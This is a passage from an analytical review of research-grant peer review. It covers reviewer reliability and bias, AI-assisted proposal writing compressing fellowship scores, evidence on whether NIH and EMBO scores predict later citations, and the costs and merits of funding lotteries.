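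Specialists do not always score more harshly. Boudreau and colleagues cite Li's study of NIH, which found that applications citing panel members' work were more likely to win. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss applications together, so specialists may favour people they know or argue for work they understand. Expertise does not necessarily bring agreement either. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) found that scores differed slightly more between more expert pairs of reviewers than between less expert pairs.

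### Inconsistency within one reviewer

If reviewers contradict their own earlier scores, some of the disagreement between reviewers must be noise. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers scored the same mock summaries twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of scores agreed only moderately, and less well when the proposal had weaknesses. Some reviewers probably remembered their first judgments, so the experiment may understate how inconsistent reviewers are.

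Few funders ask the same reviewer to score an application twice. Without repeat scores, they can't tell whether a reviewer who disagrees with the others was in a passing mood or holds a settled opinion that nobody else shares.

### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers think low agreement can be a good sign. Hargens and Herting (1990), in *Neglected Considerations in the Analysis of Agreement among Journal Referees*, argue that studies of agreement overlook how editors choose referees. An editor or a funder's programme officer may pick reviewers for their differing expertise, which lowers agreement but can improve the decision. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, adds that reviewers in the same discipline can reasonably differ over how to interpret and apply a criterion. Until researchers measure how much disagreement is of this kind, she argues,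 low reliability does not show that reviewers' differences are arbitrary.

A simple model extends the opening section's example of reviewers C and D to reviewers who make errors. Suppose merit is the sum of two equally important and unrelated parts, the method and the importance of the question. Each reviewer judges one part, with an error as large as the typical difference between applications on that part. If both reviewers judge the method, their scores correlate at 0.5, and their average correlates with merit at 0.58. If one judges importance instead, their scores don't correlate, but their average correlates with merit at 0.71.

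Averaging reviewers' scores works when strength in one part of an application can make up for weakness in another, but it works badly when one reviewer has noticed something decisive. Scores of 9, 9 and 2 have the same average as scores of 7, 7 and 6. The funder should probably reject the first application if the 2 came from the only statistician, who saw that the trial was too small to answer its question, but should ignore the 2 if it came from someone who had misread the budget. To find out why the reviewer gave a 2, the funder has to read the critiques or let the reviewers talk.

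A lone high score could also contain information that the average hides. Supporters of golden tickets, which let one reviewer get an application funded against the rest of the panel, rely on this idea. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested it on 10,625 papers rejected by a large computer-science conference, asking which ones the conference should have added if it had accepted 10 per cent more. Papers with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer (95 per cent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Papers with one such reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random.

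Citations are an imperfect measure, and conference papers are finished work rather than plans. The evidence on disagreement in general is also mixed. Wang cites Xie and colleagues, who found that papers at the same conference gained more citations when reviewers disagreed about them, even among rejected papers. Barnett and colleagues found no such link among 227 funded applications in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018). But their sample probably contained few applications that one reviewer loved and the others disliked, because these would seldom have been funded. These results give funders little reason to favour an application merely because its reviewers disagree.

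### Shared bias

Reviewers may also agree because they make the same mistake. Averaging their scores reduces errors that differ between reviewers, but not errors they share. Shared errors even raise measured reliability, because the formula counts whatever reviewers agree on as a difference between applications.

The worked example in the opening section had a variance of 0.5 between applications and an error variance of 2.0. Suppose all the reviewers also favour applicants from famous universities, and this adds a variance of 0.5 unrelated to merit.

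| Three reviewers per application | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with merit |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Shared bias | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A funder that looked only at reliability would think its process had improved. But the bias would keep the correlation with merit from exceeding 0.71, even with unlimited reviewers. Without the bias, the correlation would approach 1 as reviewers were added.

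Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. Reviewers' scores for these proposals were no more scattered than for the others, so the tendency to mark them down seems to have been widespread.

The study's evidence on novelty is weaker than its evidence on expertise. Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random, but they could not randomly assign novelty, and they had the necessary data on applicants for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They controlled for the applicants' publications and the proposal's topic and format, but could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If such proposals are not worse, reviewers are directing money away from unconventional research, and hiding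 applicants' names or averaging more scores will not correct that bias.

### Compressed scores and applications written with AI

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships require a score of at least 70 per cent. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5 per cent of proposals fell below that threshold in the latest round, down from about 20 per cent in earlier years. They link the change to the spread of large language models, which applicants can use to write better-sounding proposals.

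The timing only partly fits ChatGPT as an explanation. Munger reports in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that scores were steady from 2018 to 2024 and jumped in 2025, most of all in physics. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so any effect it had took a few years to show. That delay is possible, since the models improved and more people learned to use them.

The applicant pool also changed. Proposals rose from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Science|Business suggested in *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* that the EU had attracted researchers from abroad by advertising the fellowships in response to US science cuts. Some of these researchers may have been unusually strong applicants.

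Newcomers alone cannot explain the change, however. If 20 per cent of proposals fell below the threshold in 2024, about 2,100 failed that year, compared with about 840 in 2025. Had the same number failed in 2025 and every additional proposal passed, the failure rate would still have been about 12 per cent. Either the usual kind of applicant submitted better-looking proposals or reviewers became more generous. Language models could plausibly have made proposals look better, but the scores do not show who used them. The Commission could distinguish between the explanations by having reviewers score a mixture of old and new proposals without knowing their dates.

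Small scoring errors matter more when many proposals have similar high scores. The European Commission's score table for the 2025 call lists funding cut-offs between 93.4 and 97.6, depending on the panel. The main life-sciences competition had 3,368 proposals and a cut-off of 96.8. About 80 of those proposals scored at least 98 but less than 99, so a slightly harsher reviewer can put a proposal below dozens of competitors.

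Compression makes a ranking less reliable when the proposals grow more alike but the reviewers' errors stay the same size, or when many proposals approach the maximum score. If the differences between proposals and the errors both shrank by half, the ranking would be just as reliable. Checking whether reliability has fallen would require individual reviewers' scores, not just the distribution of final scores. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of earlier rounds, reviewers generally agreed closely, but the ICC can be low even when scores differ by only a few points, as at Foundation Dam.

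The consequences also depend on what the language models improved. If they helped applicants plan better research, funders have more good proposals to choose from, and a poor choice does less harm. If they improved only the writing, weak research is now harder to recognise. Bulla and Mikula favour the second explanation, arguing that AI-assisted writing separates a proposal's form from its scientific substance.

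Reviewers who no longer trust the writing in applications may look for other evidence. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, expect panels to rely more on preliminary data, established collaborations and past delivery. These can be good signs that a project will succeed, but applicants need earlier funding and opportunities to acquire them. If all the reviewers on a panel rely on the same evidence, they may agree more but also favour applicants whom earlier panels favoured.

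## Whether review scores predict later results

Among the grants that NIH funds, those with better scores tend to receive more citations, but the link is so weak that scores are almost no help in predicting which of two funded projects will do better. It is harder to find out whether panels reject the right applications, because most researchers have followed only the funded ones.

### Studying only the winners

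Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that a correlation between scores and citations among funded grants is not a valid test of peer review. Both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of the agency's reviews, so they had an interest in the answer, but that does not make their argument wrong.

One study examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 for new R01 grants. NIH turns panel scores into percentiles, so an application with a score of 10 is in the best tenth of those its panel reviewed. NIH funded 17 per cent of the applications, and 97 per cent of those funded had percentile scores of 30 or better. A researcher who follows only funded applications therefore learns almost nothing about whether scores worse than 30 predict later results.

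Lindner and Nakamura illustrate the effect of range restriction with a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for selecting trainee pilots. Test scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the 13 per cent of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was 0.18. The bell-curve model from the earlier sections gives about 0.34 for this group, so range restriction explains most of the drop, but probably not all of it.

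The next table applies the same model to a funder that supports the best-scored fifth of its applications. The third column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which several of the NIH studies report. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen funded grant with above-median results had a better score than a randomly chosen funded grant with below-median results. Guessing would give 0.5.

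| Correlation of scores with results, all applications | Correlation, funded fifth only | AUC, funded fifth only | Average result of the funded fifth, in standard deviations above the average application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The panel in the bottom row is very good at judging applications, but a researcher who saw only its winners would report an AUC of 0.64 and might well call that poor.

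Besides range restriction, decisions by NIH staff affect how predictive scores appear. In 15 per cent of awards, staff had passed over an application with a better score. They funded fewer than one in 30 of the applications scored between 35 and 40, and presumably chose those few for merits that the score did not reflect. Staff also negotiated with applicants to fix problems that the reviewers had found. Both practices improve the results of poorly scored grants and so make scores look less predictive than they are. NIH also cut the budgets and durations of poorly scored projects by more than those of better-scored ones, which probably has the opposite effect.

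According to Lindner and Nakamura, a proper test would require funding applications at random across the whole range of scores, without changing the projects after review. They knew of no funder that had done this.

### Conflicting results from NIH

Several of the best-known negative findings come from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the part of NIH that funds heart research. Danthi and colleagues (2014) followed 1,492 of its R01 grants and, as Wang reports, found that no citation measure rose or fell steadily as scores got worse. In *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014) adjusted the citation counts for each article's field, type and year and still found no link between scores and citations per dollar.

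Lauer and colleagues extended the work to 6,873 of the institute's grants in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015). They counted articles cited more often than 90 per cent of comparable articles. Grants with better scores produced somewhat more of these, but the AUC was only 0.52. Better-scored grants also had larger budgets, and scores showed no association with the number of top articles per dollar spent.

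In the same year, Danielle Li and Leila Agha reached a much more favourable conclusion about review scores, using more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer patents. Li and Agha compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the applications that they could not have learned from a CV.

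*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. In this group, the scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations, and the AUC was 0.54. Only grants with scores of 2 or better were clearly more productive than the rest.

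The same data can support both conclusions because Li and Agha measured differences between averages, while Fang and colleagues asked how well a score predicts the result of a single grant. In the reanalysis, each percentile point of improvement in score went with about ten more citations. Grants scored 1 would therefore have around 180 more citations on average than grants scored 20, a large difference given that the median grant in Li and Agha's sample had 116. But individual grants typically differed from the trend by about 600 citations, and much of that spread came from a few very highly cited grants. If one application scored 8 and another scored 12, a funder that always chose the 8 would fund the more cited project only slightly more often than one that tossed a coin.

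An AUC of 0.54 matches the first row of the table above. If the bell-curve model is roughly right, scores would correlate with citations at about 0.2 across all applications. That correlation is weak, but a funder choosing the best-scored fifth would still do better than one choosing at random from the same pool.

Fang and colleagues conclude that most grants scored between 3 and 20 are indistinguishable in citations, because grants at each score did not differ significantly from those at the neighbouring scores. But with about 5,000 grants per percentile point and wide variation in citations, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations. A real difference of ten would usually go undetected, so the comparison does not show that grants scored 3 are no better than those scored 20.

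Other features of the data could make scores look more predictive than they are. Papers published in 2004 received about twice as many citations as those published in 1980, and newer grants had better scores because NIH had become more selective. Fang and colleagues point out that these two trends alone could produce a correlation in their reanalysis. Li and Agha avoided the problem by comparing grants from the same year. The effect of funding is harder to rule out, because if NIH gives better-scored projects bigger budgets, they should produce more papers even when the score carries no information.

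Scores might also predict citations because reviewers and later readers both favour well-known scientists, whatever the quality of the project. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that the success of the top 2 per cent might reflect the Matthew effect, the tendency of credit to go to scientists who are already well known. Li and Agha's adjustments for past publications and institution should have removed much of this effect, but probably not all of it.

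Evidence from outside NIH is also mixed. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations among 227 projects that one biomedical programme had funded from 2,063 applications. Wang cites Guthrie and colleagues, who systematically reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance.

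In *Research Funding*, Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall call NIH's process inadequate for deciding which applications to fund. The evidence supports this criticism for how panels rank applications near the top. It does not show that NIH could fund applications ranked in the bottom half without losing anything, because there is almost no data on what those applications would produce.

### Grants that missed the line and won anyway

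NIH used some of the money from the 2009 US economic stimulus to fund applications that it would otherwise have rejected. This gave researchers a rare chance to study how such projects turned out.

Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared 165 R01 grants that had missed the heart institute's funding cutoff but received stimulus money with 458 that had met the cutoff. According to Wang, the stimulus grants were shorter and smaller, but the two groups showed no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars. Citations vary so much that 165 grants are too few to establish that the two groups were equally good.

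*Project Selection in NIH* found the opposite when it compared stimulus-funded projects across NIH with regularly funded ones. The regularly funded projects produced more publications with greater impact, were more likely to produce articles of the very highest impact, and varied more in their results. Visible features of the projects and research teams explained most of the gap, so NIH may have been using them as signs of quality.

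The two findings are compatible because one measures output per project and the other output per dollar, and a project with less money and time should produce less. Which measure is fairer depends on how research responds to money. Output per dollar seems the natural choice for a funder with a fixed budget, but it will make small grants look better, even when their ideas are no better, if doubling a grant less than doubles its output.

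Neither comparison extends far down the ranking. Most stimulus grants had narrowly missed the funding cutoff, and NIH staff had chosen them from the available applications. The comparisons suggest that a funder loses little, at least in results per dollar, by funding applications ranked slightly lower, but they don't show what would happen further down.

### Choosing better people or helping the people chosen

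Fellowship programmes can follow rejected applicants more easily than project funders can, because a person keeps publishing after a rejection even if the proposed project never happens. Comparing winners with rejected applicants avoids most of the range restriction, but winners may do better either because the panel picked more promising people (a selection effect) or because the fellowship gave them time, money and prestige (an award effect).

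*Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008) examined two programmes of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). EMBO's Long-Term Fellowships fund up to two years of postdoctoral research. An expert interviews each applicant and writes a report. Every committee member reads the report and gives a score from 1 to 10, and the committee then meets to decide. In 1998 it approved 130 of 668 applicants.

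By early 2006 the winners had published about 10 papers each and the rejected applicants about 7.7, a difference of 31 per cent (95 per cent interval 15 to 50). The winners' papers also received 22 per cent more citations each (95 per cent interval 1 to 46). In the second programme, for young group leaders, the 39 winners published 31 per cent more papers than the 258 rejected applicants, with 49 per cent more citations per paper.

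The papers that the fellowship winners had published before they applied had 53 per cent more citations each than those of the rejected applicants, so the committee evidently chose people with stronger records. Their lead in citations per paper was smaller after the award. This comparison is approximate, because the earlier papers were still collecting citations after the award and the fellowship may have drawn attention to them.

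Bornmann and colleagues also used the h-index to count the committee's mistakes. A scientist has an h-index of 5 if five of their papers have at least five citations each, but not six papers with at least six. They counted a mistake when a rejected applicant later did at least as well as the median winner, or when a winner did no better than the median rejected applicant.

| Programme | Rejected applicants who matched or beat the median winner | Winners who did no better than the median rejected applicant |
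|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Fellowships | 48% | 37% |
| Young group leaders | 32% | 26% |

A committee that chose at random would make both kinds of mistake about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count as mistakes. The fellowship committee did only modestly better than chance. The committee for group leaders did clearly better, perhaps because, as Bornmann and colleagues suggest, its applicants had longer publication records to judge. The figures again reflect the effects of the award as well as the quality of selection, so they may overstate how well both committees chose.

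Earlier work by Bornmann and Daniel examined close to 400 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, a German foundation. Based on what they had published before applying, successful applicants had a mean h-index of 3.84 and the others 2.72. This is sometimes read as further evidence of good selection, but it shows only that the foundation's choices fitted the applicants' existing records, which is much easier than predicting later results.

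Studies of other schemes for young scientists found smaller differences. Bornmann and colleagues cite Swedish and Dutch analyses in which winners' publication records were hardly better than those of rejected applicants. Both analyses compared winners only with the best rejected applicants, so a small difference is unsurprising. Winners and rejected applicants also differed little in Germany's Emmy Noether programme, which supports researchers at about the stage of starting their own group. The programme had strict entry requirements and accepted 52 per cent of applicants.

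Researchers can isolate the effect of an award by comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. If the two groups were almost equally promising, any later difference between them must come mostly from the award. Jacob and Lefgren used this method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, alongside ordinary regression in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*. They studied all applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships and R01 grants from 1980 to 2000. Either award led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20 per cent for the fellows and 7 per cent for the R01 holders.

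If EMBO's fellowships helped as much as NIH's, the award would account for roughly half of the winners' lead in publications, and the committee's selection for the rest. The award would explain about one of the 2.4 extra papers or, in percentage terms, 20 points of the 31. The two programmes differ in period and country, so the true split could be quite different, but crediting the whole gap to the committee would be a mistake.

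Funding can also have benefits other than publications. In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) studied people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. They found that receiving a fellowship made later NIH research funding more likely. Part of this effect may come from later panels treating the fellowship itself as a mark of quality.

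*Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* notes that comparing applicants just above and below the funding line has limits when NIH institutes skip some competitive applications and fund worse-scored ones that suit their priorities. Applicants on either side of the line then differ in more than luck. Rejected applicants also often find other support, such as a post on a mentor's grant or foundation money. The comparison therefore measures the fellowship's benefit over the next best option, which is smaller than its benefit over no funding.

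Wang, Jones and Wang's *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared early-career scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed. The near misses received an average of $0.29 million less from NIH over the next five years, yet those who stayed in research later outperformed the narrow winners. The funding gap had disappeared by the second five years.

Rejection may have led some of the weaker scientists to leave, which would raise the average of those who remained. Wang, Jones and Wang argue that this cannot explain the whole difference and that the setback itself may have motivated people. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that panels can pick the better scientist near the funding line. It does not contradict Jacob and Lefgren, who counted papers over five years for everyone who applied, including people who later left.

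### What citations miss

Nearly all of this evidence rests on publications and citations. Lindner and Nakamura object that scientists often cite a paper because it supports their own argument, and that striking, statistically significant findings attract more citations than equally relevant studies with small or null effects. Some of those striking findings are exaggerated or wrong. A panel could therefore look bad on citations because it rightly favoured careful, well-powered studies.

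Citations do seem to track what other scientists find useful, at least on average. In a study of clinical articles cited by Bornmann and colleagues, those that experts considered important soon after publication later received far more citations. Li and Agha's results for patents, which have little to do with academic fashion, pointed in the same direction as their results for citations.

Citations are noisy even where they are a fair measure of results. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17 per cent had no citations in the data that Fang and colleagues used. Some of these projects probably failed, but others may have produced papers that the data left out because they came out more than five years after the award or did not acknowledge the grant. Such errors weaken the measured link between scores and results, so reviewers may predict results somewhat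 better than the correlations suggest.

Other errors make review scores look more predictive than they are. If a panel and the wider field both favour fashionable topics, the panel's choices will attract citations whether or not the topics deserve the attention. Citations to funded work also don't measure what a funder lost by rejecting unconventional proposals. Guthrie and colleagues found that a bias against innovative research was the clearest documented effect of grant review.

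Publication counts can be an even poorer measure of success for fellowships than for grants. A programme may want its fellows to lead a laboratory, improve treatment in a hospital or bring a new method into industry, and a fellow can do the last two without publishing much. Bornmann and colleagues found that EMBO's winners still did better than rejected applicants when the comparison included only people who had stayed in academic science. For fellows who left, publication counts cannot show whether the fellowship was wasted or led to a successful career elsewhere.

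## The arguments for and against drawing lots

Since reviewers can barely rank the applications near the funding line, some researchers think funders should draw lots among them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Scores near the funding line do not separate better applications from worse ones.
2. Separating them by further review takes time and lets in bias.
3. A draw is cheaper and treats equals equally.

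In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall apply this argument to NIH. Reviewers would sort applications only into meritorious and not meritorious, and a computer would draw the winners from the meritorious group. If NIH could fund 10 per cent of applications, that group might contain the best 20 to 30 per cent. Fang and Casadevall keep the review stage because they think experts can still recognise infeasible or badly conceived projects.

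### What a draw costs in merit

The first premise is false if taken literally, because as long as scores have any validity, the applicant with the higher score is more likely to be the better one. How much merit a funder loses by ignoring differences in score depends on how many applicants it puts in the draw.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 awards and three reviewers score each application. As in the opening section's example, the average score has a reliability of 0.43 and correlates with merit at 0.65. The table shows the winners' average merit, in standard deviations above the average applicant. The last column repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.2, roughly what the NIH citation data suggested.

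| How the funder chooses 20 winners | Average merit, correlation 0.65 | Average merit, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 best scores win | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 15 win outright, 5 are drawn from the next 10 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 10 win outright, 10 are drawn from the next 20 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 20 are drawn from the top 40 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 20 are drawn from all 100 | 0 | 0 |

On a bell curve, the top-scoring fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation (0.655 before rounding) gives an average merit of 0.92. In the third row, the top ten have an average score of 1.76 and the next twenty 0.86. Half the winners come from each group, so the winners' average score is 1.31, and multiplying that by the correlation gives an average merit of 0.86.

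Compared with selecting the applicants with the best scores, the draw among ten applicants loses less than 2 per cent of what reviewers add over random choice. The loss is about 7 per cent for the draw among twenty and 31 per cent for the draw among the top forty.

In the same model, the first premise holds for applicants close in rank but weakens as the draw widens. The applicant in 20th place has a 51 per cent chance of being better than the one in 21st, which is barely better than chance. If ranks 16 to 25 enter the draw, the highest-ranked applicant has a 58 per cent chance of being better than the lowest-ranked. For ranks 11 to 30 the figure is 67 per cent, and for ranks 1 to 40 it is 92 per cent.

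These numbers are based on the assumptions that merit and scores both follow bell curves, that reviewers err independently and share no bias, that all awards are the same size, and that the same people apply, with the same care, whether or not there is a draw. They are averages for a large pool, and would be up to 0.01 lower with 100 applicants. If a few exceptional projects produce most of the benefit, drawing from the top forty is worse than these numbers indicate, because the best applicant then has only an even chance of an award.

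*Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) reports that statisticians and examiners made much the same objection in 1998, when Boyle proposed lotteries for borderline candidates in selection by examination. Boyle replied that higher scores may stop predicting achievement above a certain level, that a test may be biased or miss rare talents, and that an organisation gains from recruiting different kinds of people. The premise would hold if the first reply were true of grants. The evidence in the previous section is too noisy to show whether it is, but it does show that differences in scores near the top predict achievement weakly at best.

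Panels seem to think they can distinguish between most applications, since the SNSF's fellowship panels seldom used their option to draw lots. Some panel members had reservations about the method, but Bieri and colleagues report that these faded over time. The panels' confidence may have been misplaced, because the simplified procedure often gave different results from theirs for the applications they discussed.

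### The proof that drawing never helps, and the reply

In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove that a funder can always do at least as well by choosing without a draw if it has a complete probability model of how review scores relate to true quality and wants the highest expected value (Proposition 2.1). This result seems to undermine the whole case for lotteries.

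Once the reviews are in, the model assigns an expected value to every possible list of winners. A lottery picks among those lists with certain probabilities, so its expected value is a weighted average of theirs. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the funder can do at least as well by choosing the list with the highest expected value. If several lists tie for first place, drawing lots among them has the same expected value as choosing any one of them.

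This holds whatever the funder values in a set of winners. A funder that wants a varied group of projects, for example, or cares mostly about rare breakthroughs, still has no need to draw lots. But the proof takes the reviews as given and considers only the value of the chosen ranking. It leaves out the time a lottery might save, the fairness of the procedure, and any change in how people apply when they expect a lottery.

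The proposition is awkward for the SNSF, which uses a probability model to decide which proposals enter its draw. If the SNSF fully trusted that model, it could pick winners from the model's estimates. Drawing lots may make the selection only slightly worse, though. Goldberg and colleagues simulated a grant call with 350 proposals and ten reviewers, in which the funder supported the best third. The SNSF's method found about as many of the truly best proposals as choosing directly from the model's ranking. Choosing by average scores did much worse, because it did not correct for strict and lenient reviewers.

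Goldberg and colleagues defend randomisation on different grounds. They consider a funder that can estimate a range of plausible quality for each proposal but cannot reliably say how probable each value in the range is. If two proposals' ranges overlap, the funder treats either ranking of the two as possible. It then compares procedures by how well each would do under the possible ranking least favourable to it, and chooses the one that does best.

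In the worked example, suppose the top ten applicants are clearly the best, and the next twenty have overlapping ranges and compete for the other ten awards. If the funder picks ten of the twenty by any fixed rule, the ten it rejects might all be better, so it can be sure of only ten correct winners out of 20. If it draws lots, each of the twenty has an even chance, so whatever their true order, the funder can expect to choose five of the ten who deserve awards, for a total of 15 correct winners.

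The guarantee is an average over all possible draws. After the draw, the funder has one fixed list, which may be as wrong as any other. The worst case is also very pessimistic, since it leaves out that higher-scored applicants are probably somewhat better. Goldberg and colleagues accept that a funder with a trustworthy model may do better by following the model's estimates.

However, they have good reasons to distrust such models. Models of reviewers' errors have often performed poorly in practice, and funders seldom have later results to check them against. Most funders probably trust their scores a little, which puts them between the two cases. How much they trust the scores hardly matters when they draw from a narrow group whose estimates almost tie, because the draw loses almost nothing even if the model is right. Drawing from a wide group is justified only if the funder strongly distrusts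 its scores or the draw has some benefit besides picking better winners.

### Time spent applying

An obvious benefit of drawing lots is saving time, but most of the time goes into writing applications, not ranking them. Avin cites the estimate by Graves and colleagues that applicants bore 85 per cent of the cost of an Australian funding round. In a later survey, Herbert and colleagues estimated that researchers spent 550 working years on applications for the March 2012 round. Their salaries for that time came to 14 per cent of the funder's budget. A new proposal took 38 days on average, and ten extra days of work raised the chance of success by 2.8 per cent at most.

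If a funder draws lots only after applicants have written full proposals and reviewers have read them, it saves almost none of the work of writing and reviewing. NIH's central review office also cost little compared with the agency's grants. *Research Funding* puts the office's cost at 110 million dollars a year for about 75,000 applications, or roughly 1,500 dollars each, when NIH's annual budget was about 30 billion dollars.

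A funder can also avoid a long discussion without a lottery, by funding the applications with the best average scores, which it already has. The saving the SNSF estimated came from dropping the meeting, so an ordinary ranking would have saved as much.

A lottery could save much more if applicants responded to it by working less on their proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, studied this using the economic theory of contests. In their model, each scientist has a project of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. Good ideas are easier to write strong proposals about, so the contest helps the funder find good projects. But the work takes time away from research, and only part of it improves the project.

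Competition determines how much work scientists put into their proposals. If reviewers judge perfectly, each winner must write a proposal just strong enough that the next-ranked scientist would not find it worth matching. For a scientist at the funding line, the effort wasted on the proposal equals the value of the award. When awards become scarcer, the line moves up to more valuable projects, and the effort wasted there rises too.

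In a lottery, scientists compete only to qualify. If one qualifier in three wins, qualifying is worth a third as much as an award, so they will put correspondingly less work into their proposals. The table applies Gross and Bergstrom's formulas to their illustrative values, assuming perfect reviewers. Project values range from 0.25 to 1, and a third of the effort spent writing a proposal is useful to the research.

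| Funding 15% of scientists | Average value per funded project | Research lost to writing, per funded project | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best 15% win | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| The best 45% enter a draw | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The lottery funds projects that are 18 per cent less valuable on average, but it wastes 39 per cent less research time per award, so the net benefit to science is greater. Gross and Bergstrom prove that a lottery among the best 45 per cent of proposals is exactly as efficient per award as a contest that funds 45 per cent of proposals, no matter how few win the lottery.

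The values were not fitted to data, so the size of the gain is only illustrative. Imprecise reviewing also reduces the waste in an ordinary contest, because scientists have less reason to polish a proposal when reviewers will hardly notice. But many scientists want grants partly for promotion or prestige. In the model, this makes them work harder on proposals without changing who wins, and when awards are scarce, a contest can then do science more harm than good.

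There is little evidence on applicants' behaviour. When the Australian funder halved the length of its application form in 2014, researchers spent more time on their applications, which fits the idea that their effort depends on the stakes and not on the paperwork. But Gross and Bergstrom knew of no data comparing lotteries with contests. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that applicants in pilot studies spent as long on proposals when there was a partial lottery as they did without one. The source it cites appears to be Gross and Bergstrom's article, which contains no such pilot.

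How much effort a lottery saves applicants also depends on its design. If the best applicants still win outright, anyone who might be among them has a reason to keep polishing their proposal. Gross and Bergstrom found that a lottery with several tiers, in which better proposals get better odds, falls between a contest and a simple draw in both wasted effort and the value of the proposals funded. The narrow draws that sacrifice the least merit will therefore probably save the least effort. A funder can reduce the writing directly by holding the draw before anyone prepares a full application, as did the German programme studied in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*.

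Some of the effort that a lottery saves may have been worthwhile. *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* raises the concern that applicants would develop their ideas less thoroughly. Gross and Bergstrom's model partly accounts for this by counting a third of the effort as useful, but it keeps the set of possible projects fixed. In practice, an easier application could attract people with weaker projects, which reviewers would also have to read. How carefully people applied would depend mostly on how strict the qualifying standard was.

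Fang and Casadevall also hope to save time by letting unsuccessful applications go into the next draw without a rewrite. They would hold a draw every four months and allow each researcher one application at a time. The number of applications in each draw could grow quickly. If 25 new applications qualified each time and ten won, 70 would be competing by the fourth draw, and the chance of winning would have fallen from 40 per cent to 14 per cent. The number would grow more slowly if researchers who were waiting stopped writing new applications.

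Some researchers would go further and abolish review. *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding* sketches a case for this. If applicants' time cost 14 per cent of the Australian budget and made up 85 per cent of the total cost, the whole process cost about 16.5 per cent of the budget. Replacing it with a random choice would be worthwhile only if selecting the best-scored fifth raised the value of the research by less than 16.5 per cent. At a correlation of 0.65 between scores and merit, a standard deviation of merit would have to be worth less than about 18 per cent of an average project, and projects probably differ by more than that. At a correlation of 0.2 the limit would be about 60 per cent, so a pure lottery is not absurd if scores are that uninformative. But with no standard to meet, anyone could enter, and the average applicant would probably get worse.

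### Fairness and bias

Boyle thought it unfair to draw a sharp line between candidates whose scores differ by no more than chance would produce. By that standard, giving 20 awards strictly by rank is unfair, because the applicant in 20th place gets an award and the one in 21st gets nothing. If the top ten win outright and the next twenty enter a draw for the other ten awards, those two applicants have equal chances. But the chance of an award then falls from 100 to 50 per cent between 10th and 11th place, and from 50 per cent to zero between 30th and 31st. The political theorist Barbara Goodwin extended this reasoning, arguing that everyone should enter the draw, with better candidates getting better odds.

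Boyle's critics replied that a ranking is already fair if every applicant faces the same random errors, because losing to a harsh review is bad luck, much like losing a draw. This is a good answer unless reviewers systematically mark some people down, so the fairness argument for lotteries depends largely on whether reviewers are biased.

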